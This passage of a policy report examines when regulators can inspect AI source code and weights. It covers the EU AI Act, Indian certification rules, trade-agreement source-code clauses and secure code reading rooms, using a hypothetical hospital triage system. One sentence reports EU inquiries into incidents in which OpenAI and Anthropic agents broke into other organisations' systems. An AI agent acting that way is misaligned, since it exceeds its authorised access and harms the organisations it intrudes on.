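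Article 74 doesn't mention model weights. In certain conformity assessments, the Act lets a notified body see a trained model and its parameters as a last resort, but it doesn't explicitly give market surveillance authorities the same right. They would have to rely on their general powers or argue that "source code" includes the weights. A country writing its own law can avoid that argument by listing weights among the things its regulator may inspect.

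### Reaching Orrin's model

If the tests had pointed to Orrin's model, Tessel's code would have been little help. Under Article 75, as worded before the Omnibus, a national authority that cannot get the information it needs about the model can send a reasoned request to the AI Office. Within 30 days, the AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the high-risk system complies. A small authority can therefore get help from a body with power over Orrin.

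Article 92 also allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, either to check the developer's compliance when documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusal. Before making the request, the AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

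Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, fills in the details and goes much further than Article 74. Access can cover the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model, and can let evaluators inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may include every level of access the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation.

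The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the developer cannot learn which tests they run. But the same logs might reveal an evaluator who was copying the weights. Developers can reasonably object if the Commission cannot monitor its evaluators as closely as the developers could.

The rules for outside experts provide some reassurance. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months and assess the expert's security arrangements. Developers can object to an expert if they give reasons, and the Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect developers' secrets.

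Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to maintain confidentiality. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The article expressly protects source code and trade secrets. It also lets the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. Arvenia could seek such an arrangement, and might then learn what an EU authority had found in Sorrel without asking Tessel for the code again.

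A developer that refuses access to a general-purpose model risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider in Tessel's position faces the same maximum if it fails to demonstrate its system's compliance when an authority asks, though for a small firm the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The Commission can also order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market.

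### What authorities have done so far

National authorities have had little reason so far to use Article 74 against a system like Sorrel, because the high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027. Many countries may not be ready even then. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing described in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

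The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it has started using them. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that they went to more than thirty developers. Some questions were about the safety of the most advanced models, and others were about copyright and transparency.

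The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the two companies had voluntarily provided documents, which the Office found insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

In November the Commission went back to both companies with more questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the European Council, where the leaders of EU countries meet, to ensure full enforcement, from evaluations to market removal and fines. The campaigners and researchers who signed it worry that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, which the EU cannot yet verify. As of late November, the Commission was still asking for information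 and had not announced an inspection of anyone's code or weights.

### India's two demands

India made a much broader demand of firms that sell internet-connected security cameras. Since April 2025, they have had to submit hardware, software and source code to government laboratories before selling a new model. FBC News' *India's alarm over Chinese spying rocks the surveillance industry* (2025), a Reuters report, describes a meeting on 3 April 2025 at which officials refused manufacturers' pleas for a delay. The firms complained about the scrutiny of their code, slow factory inspections and a shortage of laboratories. Officials replied that the policy "addresses a genuine security issue". In 2021, a minister had told parliament that government institutions had a million cameras from Chinese companies, and that there were weaknesses in how video went to servers abroad.

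A year later, India used its certification rules to bar Chinese companies from selling these cameras, according to Krishnan's *Blocking with One Hand, Incentivizing with the Other* (2026). Krishnan thinks security is only part of the reason, because the government also gives Indian suppliers priority in its tenders. Indian firms held 80% of the market by 2025. They had been growing for years, so the code inspections can't explain all of that share, but a foreign manufacturer could reasonably suspect that safety was not the only aim.

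In January 2026, Reuters reported that India was considering making 83 smartphone security standards compulsory. Government-designated laboratories would review manufacturers' source code to check their security claims. The Star's version of the story, *India proposes forcing smartphone makers to give source code in security overhaul* (2026), quotes the manufacturers' association MAIT as calling such a review "not possible" because of secrecy and privacy. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian rights group quoted by Business Recorder, objected on behalf of phone users, who would have had to trust the state with confidential code and lasting controls on their devices.

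The IT ministry denied the report in the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY is conducting routine stakeholder consultations on safety and security requirements* (2026). The Week's *No mandate from govt on source code sharing says MAIT* (2026) reports that MAIT then said a June 2025 memorandum had already overruled any reading of the standards that required firms to share code. This is a little puzzling, since Reuters had seen a confidential MAIT document objecting to code review. Either way, phone makers do not have to hand over source code.

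The memorandum's replacement wording, quoted in a newspaper article on LexisNexis, calls for an internal test report that omits intellectual property but gives the number of security weaknesses at each risk level. This protects the code completely but leaves the laboratory little to check. Under Article 74, by contrast, an authority that doubted such a report could ask for the data behind it, and eventually for the code.

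### China and South-East Asia

China's past demands explain some of the exporters' suspicion. In late 2014 its banking regulator issued rules that would have required firms selling technology to banks to file their source code with the authorities. The regulator suspended the rules in 2015 after foreign governments and companies protested. Apple refused a Chinese request for source code between 2014 and 2016, according to the Reuters story in The Star.

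China's written law has since become milder. Its foreign investment law, in force since 2020, forbids officials from using administrative measures to force technology transfer. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to inspectors on request, and require inspectors to keep trade secrets confidential. This is closer to a European request for documentation than to a demand for code, but the rules also call for "necessary" technical support, which inspectors could interpret broadly.

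Mahusin and Prilliadi describe three narrower rules in South-East Asia. They distinguish access, where officials examine code under controlled conditions, from disclosure, where the code reaches a wider group or the public.

| Country | Rule | Would it help with Sorrel? |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Firms that write customised software for public bodies must provide the source code or place it in escrow, meaning with a third party | Only if Tessel had customised Sorrel for the ministry |
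| Malaysia | Criminal investigators with a magistrate's warrant can compel access to encrypted data and, where necessary, source code | Only after a suspected crime |
| Thailand | Agencies can disclose trade secrets to protect public health, safety or the wider public interest, but not for commercial purposes | Only once an agency had the secret |

Unlike the other two, Thailand's rule concerns what an agency may tell others. It could help after a death, when a Thai hospital needs to know that Sorrel has a dangerous flaw. None of the three rules would let a safety institute examine a standard foreign product before hospitals start using it.

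### Leaks, copying and espionage

Exporters' best argument against sharing source code is that a leak can't be undone. A court can order a regulator to pay compensation, but competitors would still know the scoring rule. If thirty importing countries each keep a copy of Sorrel's code, the code is only as safe as the copy held by the least careful country. A leak could also help attackers find security flaws.

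Regulators can lose confidential files. In December 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency while it was reviewing covid vaccines, and some of the vaccine makers' documents later appeared online. This happened to a careful agency with long experience of trade secrets, so Tessel has reason to worry that a new institute in a small country might not keep its code safe.

In the worst case, a state wants the secrets for itself. The EU's trade-secret directive lists economic espionage, from inside or outside the Union, among the dangers to firms. A company cannot easily tell whether the official reading its code also works for an intelligence service or a state-owned competitor. Orrin would have even more to lose than Tessel, because anyone who obtained its weights could run the model without paying for it.

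Regulators can reply that they already handle trade secrets, since drug and pesticide firms have submitted theirs for decades. Leaks also come from inside companies. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing hundreds of confidential files about AI while secretly working for Chinese firms. No foreign regulator was involved, so refusing inspections would not have prevented that theft. Refusing them would, however, leave hospitals unable to check the provider's explanation of why sickle-cell patients wait longer.

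Regulators have the stronger case for being able to see code in some circumstances, but exporters are right that it matters who sees it and where the copy is kept. A law like Article 74 answers much of the exporters' complaint by letting regulators demand code only after other checks have proved insufficient. Arvenia would also need inspectors with no ties to Tessel's competitors, criminal penalties for leaking, and a system secure enough to hold the code. If it can't afford a secure system, it should ask to read the code on a machine that Tessel controls instead of taking a copy. It also has to check its trade agreements, because some of them restrict demands for source code even when domestic law allows them.

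## Trade-agreement clauses that restrict demands for source code

Many trade agreements contain a source-code clause, in which governments agree, with certain exceptions, not to make foreign firms hand over or reveal their source code. Arvenia could therefore breach a trade agreement even if it copied Article 74 of the EU AI Act almost word for word. *Algorithms Off-limits?* (Irion, 2022) dates the first binding source-code clauses to 2018. Governments introduced them to prevent forced technology transfer, where foreign firms must give up secrets to enter a market.

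The promise is between governments, so if Arvenia broke it, Belmark's government could complain but Tessel normally couldn't, as Jones and colleagues point out. Tessel would first have to persuade Belmark's government that a triage program was worth a trade dispute.

### The parts of a clause

One of the oldest such clauses is Article 14.17 of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada, Malaysia and, more recently, Britain. It bars members from requiring "the transfer of, or access to, source code" owned by a firm from another member as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software.

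The clause forbids Arvenia from requiring the transfer of source code or access to it. Arvenia's institute can still ask Tessel for the code, and Tessel can agree. "Transfer" means handing over a copy. "Access" is broader and probably includes letting an inspector read the code on a machine that Tessel controls. That arrangement would reduce the risk of a leak, but the clause would still forbid Arvenia from requiring it.

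Protection depends on who owns the code. An agreement between Arvenia and Belmark would cover Tessel's code but not Orrin's, because Orrin is a Corland company. The CPTPP also protects only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure, but the article defines neither term. A program sold to a few dozen hospitals may not be mass-market, and an emergency department may well be critical infrastructure, so Sorrel could lose the clause's protection for either reason.

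The penalty for refusing may also affect whether a demand for source code counts as a condition of sale. If Arvenia stops hospitals from buying Sorrel until Tessel shows its code, access is plainly a condition of sale. Suppose a patient dies, an investigator demands the code, and the penalty for refusing is a fine. Arvenia could argue that the demand isn't a condition of sale, because Tessel may go on selling Sorrel either way. That argument is much weaker if the penalty is a sales ban.

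The CPTPP clause has exceptions for commercially negotiated contracts, patent matters, and orders to change code to comply with the law, but none for a regulator who wants to read the code. On a literal reading, Arvenia could order Tessel to correct a rule that delays sickle-cell patients, but could not require Tessel to show the corrected code as a condition of sale.

Newer clauses also require safeguards against leaks when officials obtain code. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) adds in a footnote that showing code to a regulator does not harm the code's status as a trade secret. These safeguards benefit providers because their own government can complain if an importing country is careless with the code.

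### How the wording differs

| Agreement | What the ban covers | Only as a condition of market entry? | Who can still require access to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, except in critical infrastructure | Yes | No general exception for regulators |
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Yes | Regulators and courts, for a specific investigation, inspection or similar proceeding |
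| UK–India, Article 12.15 | Source code and algorithms embedded in it | No | Regulators, courts, tribunals and designated conformity assessment bodies, for an investigation, inspection or similar proceeding |
| US Agreements on Reciprocal Trade | Technology, production processes, source code and "other proprietary knowledge" | Yes | Regulators and courts, for a specific investigation, inspection or similar proceeding |

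The UK–India agreement's chapter on *Digital Trade* has the broadest ban on demands for source code, because the ban applies whether or not the demand is a condition of sale. But its exceptions are also broader. Accredited testing bodies, as well as regulators, can require access, and the inspection doesn't have to be "specific". Officials must limit access to the people who are essential to the work.

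A footnote to the same clause confirms that the exceptions include demands designed to promote algorithmic accountability. These demands must still be connected to an investigation, inspection or similar proceeding, so the footnote doesn't quite create a separate ground for access. In practice, it helps answer a provider who claims that the negotiators never meant "inspection" to include checking for unfair treatment.

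The US Agreements on Reciprocal Trade are ten deals from the second Trump administration, with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, sets out their wording. The partners promise not to demand secrets from American firms, but the United States makes no matching promise. In Taiwan's agreement, the United States affirms only that it has no such measures in place.

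Malaysia has the most room to regulate. The *Malaysia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) has six exceptions: commercial contracts, software for critical infrastructure, legally required changes to code, government procurement, specific investigations, and measures to keep the financial system sound. The critical infrastructure exception could help with a hospital system, but it allows access only as far as necessary to keep the infrastructure working. An inspector who wanted to check whether Sorrel treats two language groups equally might struggle to justify the request under that exception.

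CCIA writes that most of the ten agreements exclude government procurement, but in the clauses it reproduces, only the five with Argentina, Bangladesh, Ecuador, Indonesia and Malaysia do. For a health ministry in one of the other five countries, the lack of this exclusion could matter more than anything else in the text.

The EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore lets public authorities obtain source code, but access has to be "proportionate and targeted". In *Digital Trade Agreements*, a paper for the campaign network European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2025) objects that a large company could delay any broad or regular check by calling it disproportionate. This seems a bigger danger for future laws than for the AI Act, because Article 74 of the Act already limits authorities to reasoned requests about a single system.

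Some of these agreements are not yet in force. The CPTPP has been in force since December 2018 and USMCA since July 2020. Britain and India signed theirs in July 2025. The EU and Singapore signed in May 2025, and on 13 November the European Parliament voted on concluding the agreement (European Parliament, 2026). Each of the ten American agreements takes effect only after both sides have finished their domestic procedures and notified each other in writing, and some then require a wait of up to 90 days. A ministry should check for those notifications before it changes a law to suit an agreement its government has only signed.

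### Whether the clauses cover weights

Jones and colleagues warn that the clauses don't define "source code of software" and that computer scientists have no settled definition either. They think a tribunal could reasonably read the term to include algorithms, training data and datasets. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires tribunals to give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning in light of their context and the treaty's purpose.

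The ordinary meaning of "source code" gives only weak support for including a model's weights. Irion shows that source code can include programs written by a machine or drawn as diagrams, but a file of several billion numbers isn't a program in any of these senses. In the UK–India chapter, an algorithm is a defined sequence of steps to solve a problem. The chapter's clause covers only algorithms embedded in the source code, and weights are usually stored in a separate file.

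Orrin has a better argument based on the clause's purpose. Its inference code may be unremarkable, while the weights are very expensive to produce, so it would be strange to protect the code but not the weights. A tribunal might find this persuasive, but it would also have to explain why governments that wanted to protect weights did not mention them.

The American agreements avoid the problem by banning demands for "other proprietary knowledge", which seems to include unpublished weights. But the exception for investigations mentions only source code and algorithms expressed in it. Read literally, the agreements would let a regulator investigating a death make an American firm produce the code, but would not let the regulator make access to the weights a condition for staying on the market.

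A provider might even use the same wording to resist demands for technical documentation. It could argue that a file describing its design choices and training methods is proprietary knowledge, and that a country which demands the file before sale is forcing a disclosure. This reading probably goes too far. Governments have long required safety files for medicines and machines, and ten of them are unlikely to have meant to give this up in a clause about technology transfer. But the wording leaves room for the argument, and a small country may not want to dispute it with the United States.

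Irion also worries about application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other programs send a system inputs and receive its outputs. Because APIs are written in source code, she concludes that the clauses protect them too, and that governments could not require even the access needed for black-box tests. Jones and colleagues share the concern. The concern is more convincing when a law makes firms disclose or redesign an interface than when it lets an auditor use one. If Orrin has to answer 2,200 test queries, the institute sees the answers but none of Orrin's code. Under the American agreements, however, Orrin could argue that answering the queries gives access to "a particular technology", which the ban also covers.

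### Six demands under three agreements

The table covers three agreements that Arvenia could have with Tessel's home country, each considered separately. A point is "settled" if the agreement's wording leaves little room for another reading, whether or not a tribunal has ruled on it.

| Arvenia's demand | CPTPP | UK–India | US–Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every provider must deposit its code before sale | Settled: forbidden, if the clause covers the software | Arguable: probably forbidden unless someone examines the code | Settled: forbidden, unless another exception such as critical infrastructure applies |
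| A regulator reads the code every year as a routine | Arguable: depends on the penalty for refusing | Settled: allowed | Arguable: depends on the word "specific" |
| An institute without regulatory powers asks for the code | Settled: allowed | Settled: allowed | Settled: allowed |
| The law makes providers show their code to a private auditor before sale | Arguable: probably forbidden | Arguable: depends on whether the auditor is a designated conformity assessment body | Arguable: probably forbidden |
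| The ministry requires access to code in its purchase contract | Settled: allowed | Settled: allowed | Settled: allowed |
| A regulator demands the weights alone before sale | Arguable: probably allowed | Arguable: probably allowed | Arguable: probably forbidden |

Whether the yearly inspection is allowed can depend on the word "specific". A regulator in Malaysia's position could argue that visiting Tessel on 3 March to examine version 4.2 of Sorrel is as specific as an inspection can be. An American provider would reply that the word has to exclude something, and that it excludes scheduled checks that every firm faces without any suspicion. The provider's reading seems slightly better, because otherwise a government could turn any general requirement into a series of specific inspections. A regulator that chooses a product for a stated reason, such as complaints from doctors, has a much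 stronger case.

The institute without regulatory powers may ask Tessel for source code under all three agreements because it isn't requiring anything, but Tessel can refuse. If Arvenia passed a law banning the sale of triage software unless the seller satisfies the institute, the request would become a requirement, and the institute might not count as a "regulatory body" entitled to an exception. Arvenia might therefore be in a better legal position if it gave the institute a modest, clearly defined power to inspect than if the ministry applied pressure on the institute's behalf.

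The exceptions are harder to apply to private auditors. The UK–India exception covers "designated" conformity assessment bodies but doesn't define the term. Jones and colleagues see this as a particular problem for Britain, which hopes to rely on private firms for much of its AI auditing. Under the US–Malaysia text, a regulator could perhaps demand the code for a specific examination and then hire a private auditor as its own expert, bound to secrecy. The legal demand would still come from the regulator, but the text doesn't clearly permit or forbid this arrangement.

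Procurement is the easiest route because all three agreements exclude it. Jones and colleagues identify two limits. When the government pays private hospitals to provide public care, the hospitals buy the software and the exclusion may not apply. In a long supply chain, the important model may also belong to a firm that has no contract with the government, as Orrin's does. If Orrin refuses to give Tessel the access the ministry wants, the ministry can only buy something else.

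The agreements also differ in who decides disputed cases. The US–Malaysia agreement provides for consultations "when practicable", after which either side may act under its own law, with no panel of judges to settle the dispute. Under Bangladesh's agreement, the United States may restore its earlier tariff on some or all Bangladeshi goods if consultations fail. A country could therefore lose far more in clothing exports than it would gain from inspecting one company's code, even if its interpretation of "specific" was sensible.

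### When no listed exception applies

Most of these agreements also have general exceptions that let a government break a rule for reasons such as protecting human life or health. A triage system is probably one of the strongest cases Arvenia could bring under such an exception. But Irion notes that the government has to prove its case, and that the lack of international standards for checking algorithms makes the outcome hard to predict.

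The usual test is whether the measure is necessary, so Belmark would ask whether Arvenia could have protected patients in a way that restricted trade less. Arvenia could compare error rates between language groups without seeing the source code, but it probably could not check whether Sorrel sends dates of birth to Corland. The institute should therefore write down, before demanding any code, which question it could not answer another way.

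Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the general exceptions offer little protection and cites a review of similar exceptions in World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements, in which only 2 of 48 attempts to use them succeeded. That record probably overstates the danger, because it covers only measures that another country disliked enough to challenge and leaves out all the health and safety rules that went unchallenged. Even so, Arvenia probably shouldn't build an inspection programme on a general exception alone.

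### The argument over preventive audits

Irion's main objection is that the exceptions in most clauses suit a regulator who already suspects a problem, whereas an audit before sale is meant to find problems that nobody suspects. In her view, a law requiring independent code audits or certification would conflict with the clauses unless a general exception applied. She adds that the exceptions give access only to government bodies, although academics, journalists and private experts have found many of the faults in algorithms.

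One of her examples is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars cheated in emissions tests. American academics analysed the software and found the code responsible. Under the American wording, a regulator could obtain code for an investigation like that. But the cars were already on the road by then, and a similar delay with a triage system would mean patients had already waited too long.

Jones and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the clauses may offer little protection, because governments known for forcing disclosure had not signed agreements containing them. Trade-secret law already gives firms a claim they can pursue without waiting for their government. The Waitangi Tribunal, which examines claims by Māori against the state, found that the source-code clause in the CPTPP did not adequately address Māori concerns about biased assumptions in algorithms and training data. New Zealand then stopped negotiating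 such clauses.

Exporters defend these clauses by pointing out that governments can demand source code for reasons other than safety, as many foreign firms suspected China was doing with its 2014 rules for bank technology. CCIA describes the clauses as a way to stop regulators from using licensing, certification or market-entry rules to obtain secrets or push firms towards local technology. Exporters object to preventive code audits because an official who wanted to help a local competitor would also ask for every firm's code before sale and call it a safety check. If access is limited to specific investigations, officials must name a product and a reason, and governments hold much less secret code.

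CCIA also emphasises that all ten American agreements let regulators and courts obtain code for investigations, inspections and enforcement. A country can therefore get what it needs once it has evidence of harm, and it can test the product before then. Small exporters have another reason to favour the clauses, because a firm with one valuable program and no lawyers abroad can't realistically sue a foreign ministry over a leak.

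One of the critics' points has become weaker since 2024. India began demanding source code from camera makers in April 2025 and signed its agreement with Britain three months later, so at least one government that makes such demands has now accepted a clause restricting them. It is doubtful, though, that the clause would help a British camera maker. If India has designated its laboratories as conformity assessment bodies, and they examine the code they receive, the exception that allows honest audits also seems to allow India's whole programme, which is the practice exporters fear.

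The exceptions are adequate for investigating harm, as CCIA argues, but most are inadequate for preventing it, as Irion argues. The UK–India text shows that a clause can allow both. The phrase "other proprietary knowledge" is more worrying than the restriction on code, because it might keep technical documentation from auditors too.

### What happened to the EU AI Act

A clause can influence a law without anyone bringing a dispute. Bertuzzi (2023), in Euractiv's *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, reported that the European Commission's trade department sent its digital policy department several requests about the draft AI Act. The report was based on internal documents that Irion had obtained through a freedom of information request. According to the documents, the EU used a digital trade agreement as the basis for restricting the access to source code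 that the law would give public authorities and external auditors.

In June 2022 Irion filed a public request, *Legal assessment of digital trade/ e-commerce chapters in EU FTAs*, for trade department documents from 2017 to 2022 that mentioned source code, trade secrets, algorithms or artificial intelligence. She particularly wanted any legal assessment of whether the clauses were compatible with EU law. The request was partly successful.

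In April 2023 a campaign group made a similar request, asking the Commission for everything its trade department had sent or received about the AI Act. The Commission missed its deadlines and eventually identified 14 documents. It withheld two completely and parts of two others, mainly because publication could weaken the EU's position in trade talks, including those at the WTO, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access* (2024). The Commission released more in September 2024, after the Act had become law.

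The Commission had a legitimate concern about its negotiating position, and the Ombudsman found no obvious error in how the Commission applied the secrecy rules. But the group wanted to know whether the EU was putting trade negotiations ahead of its own lawmaking, and it got the fuller answer too late to influence the vote.

The documents are good evidence that trade commitments affected the draft, but weaker evidence of how much access auditors lost as a result. Lawmakers also heard from companies that wanted the same restriction for their own reasons, and might have narrowed access without the trade commitments. Regulators kept a power to see code, so the loss falls mainly on outside auditors, who have no comparable right under Article 74.

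India may now face a similar constraint. Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* describes a broad ban on demands for source code, with narrow exceptions that apply mostly after something has gone wrong. The article contrasts this with the UK–India text and its footnote on algorithmic accountability. It also criticizes an imbalance, because EU authorities can use Article 74 while India has less power over European systems. Part of that imbalance comes from India's own law rather than the treaty. India could pass a similar provision, which might fit within the exceptions for investigations, but regular audits before sale would be harder to defend.

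### Where the negotiations stand

Governments have not agreed on a worldwide rule on demands for source code. Dozens of WTO members spent years negotiating an agreement on electronic commerce. Irion reported in 2022 that the United States, the EU and Japan wanted a source-code clause, while China and a number of developing countries opposed one. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support, saying it needed room to regulate technology. The text negotiators settled on in July 2024 has no source-code clause.

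The United States then reversed its policy. Malaysia signed its agreement in October 2025, and the other nine agreements have nearly the same core wording. Industry groups also want to keep the older clauses. According to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Negotiations*, nearly every major group asked the US Trade Representative to preserve the whole of USMCA's digital trade chapter. Public Citizen is a consumer advocacy group that opposes the chapter.

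The three USMCA countries did not renew the agreement at its first joint review in July 2026. It remains in force until 2036, with a review every year, so Article 19.16 still applies. Each review gives the industry and its critics another chance to seek changes to the text.

On 22 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky, both Democrats, wrote to the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, asking him to remove the source-code clause from any revised agreement. They were also concerned that companies wanted to extend the clause to stop governments from asking how a model's weights operate. They asked Greer to answer six questions by 5 August, including whether the administration would promise not to sign trade agreements that override federal, state or local AI laws, and whether anyone had offered secrecy clauses in exchange for political donations.

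Warren and Schakowsky present the clause as protecting American technology companies from American regulators. The wording only partly supports this, because Article 19.16 protects software owned by a person of another member country. California can demand code from a Californian firm without breaking USMCA. But a state law that applied to everyone who sells there would also cover Canadian and Mexican firms, which the article protects. A legislature that had to exempt foreign competitors might well drop the requirement.

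Britain and the United States reached an Economic Prosperity Deal in May 2025, which CCIA classes as a framework for later negotiations rather than a binding agreement. Both governments have signed source-code clauses in other trade agreements, but with different exceptions. If British negotiators accepted the standard American wording, they would give up the kind of access for conformity assessment bodies that they secured with India, along with much of the legal basis for private audits of American systems.

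One point to check in a digital trade agreement between Canada and the EU is whether the source-code clause mentions algorithms. USMCA, which binds Canada, expressly covers algorithms expressed in code. The EU's agreements with Japan, Mexico and Britain don't mention them. Irion doubts that this makes much difference for an algorithm written as code, but a broad definition of "algorithm" could help a provider argue that a model's weights are covered too.

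The members of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian countries, come to their Digital Economy Framework Agreement with very different obligations under other trade agreements. Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam belong to the CPTPP, while Cambodia, Indonesia and Malaysia have signed the American agreements. All of these countries also took part in a large Asia-Pacific trade agreement in 2020 that has no source-code clause, so there is a precedent for leaving one out. Malaysia's American agreement also requires it to consult the United States before entering a digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests".

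### Wording that would leave room for audits

Jones and colleagues would prefer to remove source-code clauses and improve the rules on trade secrets instead. If governments keep the clauses, they want a narrow definition of source code that expressly excludes APIs. They also want the exceptions to cover assessments "by or on behalf of" a regulator, so a private auditor hired by Arvenia's institute would qualify if the institute had regulatory powers. Their broadest proposal is a general right to regulate the risks of AI, modelled on the protection for privacy rules in the EU's trade agreements.

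Exporters would have good reason to oppose that last proposal, since a government could describe almost any demand for secrets as a response to AI risk. The narrower changes are easier to defend. Arvenia could start from the UK–India clause, add the words "on behalf of", and accept strict limits on who sees the code and where they keep it. If its partner insists on protecting "other proprietary knowledge", the exception for investigations should use the same words, so that a regulator can get access to everything the ban covers.

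A small country may have to sign whatever its larger partner offers, but it should at least insist on an exclusion for government procurement, which Malaysia obtained and Cambodia did not. With that exclusion, the health ministry can still refuse to buy Sorrel unless Tessel agrees to an inspection.

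## Inspecting code under supervision: secure rooms, escrow and their record

If Tessel agrees to an inspection, the ministry must still decide who will read Sorrel's code, where they will read it and what they may take away. Governments and technology companies have made such arrangements for more than twenty years. Most concerned ordinary software rather than AI, but a few have unusually detailed public records.

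### Five ways to protect the code

A confidentiality agreement is a contract in which inspectors promise not to reveal what they learn. It costs little, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying a file, and inspectors can be penalised only after they break it. Vetting means a government checks inspectors' backgrounds before they see anything sensitive. In a secure reading room, inspectors study code on machines that don't let them copy it. In escrow, a third party holds a copy of the code and releases it only on set conditions, such as the provider's bankruptcy. A trusted intermediary is an organisation that inspects the code for a government and reports what it finds, so that officials never see the code themselves.

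Most real arrangements combine several of these. The table shows how each one usually works, though a contract can change almost any entry.

| Safeguard | What the auditor sees | What may leave | Who usually pays | If something leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Whatever the provider hands over | Copies, which the auditor later returns or deletes | Each side pays its own costs | Hard to trace; the provider can sue |
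| Vetted inspectors | The same, and often more sensitive material | Depends on the other safeguards | The government pays for the checks | Few suspects; loss of clearance, possibly prosecution |
| Secure reading room | Code on the room's machines, with approved tools | Findings and checked notes, but no code | The provider pays for the room, the visitor for staff and travel | Access records show who opened what; exclusion, a lawsuit or the police |
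| Escrow | Nothing until a release condition occurs | A full copy, after release | Buyer or provider, as agreed | Before release, the escrow agent is the obvious suspect and is liable under its contract |
| Trusted intermediary | The intermediary sees the code, the government a report | The report | Usually the provider | The intermediary can lose the contract and face a lawsuit |

An escrow agent may store the code for years without anybody inspecting it. If Tessel leaves a component out of the deposit, the ministry might discover this only after Tessel has gone bankrupt and there is nobody left to ask. The ministry can avoid this by paying someone to build a working copy of Sorrel from it as soon as it arrives, and again after major updates.

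### Reading rooms at Microsoft and Kaspersky

Microsoft started letting governments read the source code of Windows in January 2003 through its Government Security Program. Microsoft (2003) presented the program as a way to give governments confidence in the security of Windows. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Launches Government Security Program*, participants paid no fee, and Russia and NATO were among the first to sign. The company also had a commercial motive, because many people believed that open-source rivals, whose code anyone can read, were more secure.

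Microsoft chooses which governments to admit to its source-code programme. Redmond Channel Partner's *Government Source Code Review Program Expanded to Office* (2004) reported that about 60 countries qualified, mainly because their laws would discourage their governments from taking Microsoft's intellectual property. Arvenia's secrecy law could therefore determine whether a provider admits Arvenian inspectors. More than 40 countries and international organisations now participate in Microsoft's *Government Security Program*.

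Officials inspecting Microsoft's code usually have to start with a read-only web portal, using individual logins. They can then visit a centre in the United States, Ireland, Singapore or Brazil for between one day and two weeks. Microsoft's *Transparency Centers* explains that visitors work on a private network, can bring their own tools if Microsoft approves them, and can compare individual programs with the versions it ships. Nobody can read all of Windows in two weeks, but a team could examine one important part, such as the random number generator that encryption relies on.

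Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened its code under more pressure. The US government banned its products from federal computers in 2017 over alleged ties to Russian intelligence, which the company denied. That October it launched its Global Transparency Initiative, as Meyer (2017) reported. The company now has 13 centres where customers and national cybersecurity agencies can read the code of the products it installs on customers' machines. They can also rebuild the programs to check that the results match the public versions.

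Kaspersky reserves the right to refuse visits that could cause a security breach, and warns that it will report abuse to the local police. It never admits intelligence or law enforcement agencies capable of cyberattacks. This is sensible, because anyone who finds a flaw in antivirus software could use it to break into the computers it protects. But a government's best inspectors often work for such agencies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, so the rule seems to exclude it.

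Neither company's description of its centres includes any findings by visitors. The two programmes are useful examples of how to run a reading room, but they provide little evidence about whether reading rooms make products safer.

### Huawei's centre in Banbury

The best evidence on supervised code inspection comes from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company whose equipment runs in many British phone and broadband networks. In November 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) decided which products the centre examined, and the staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers.

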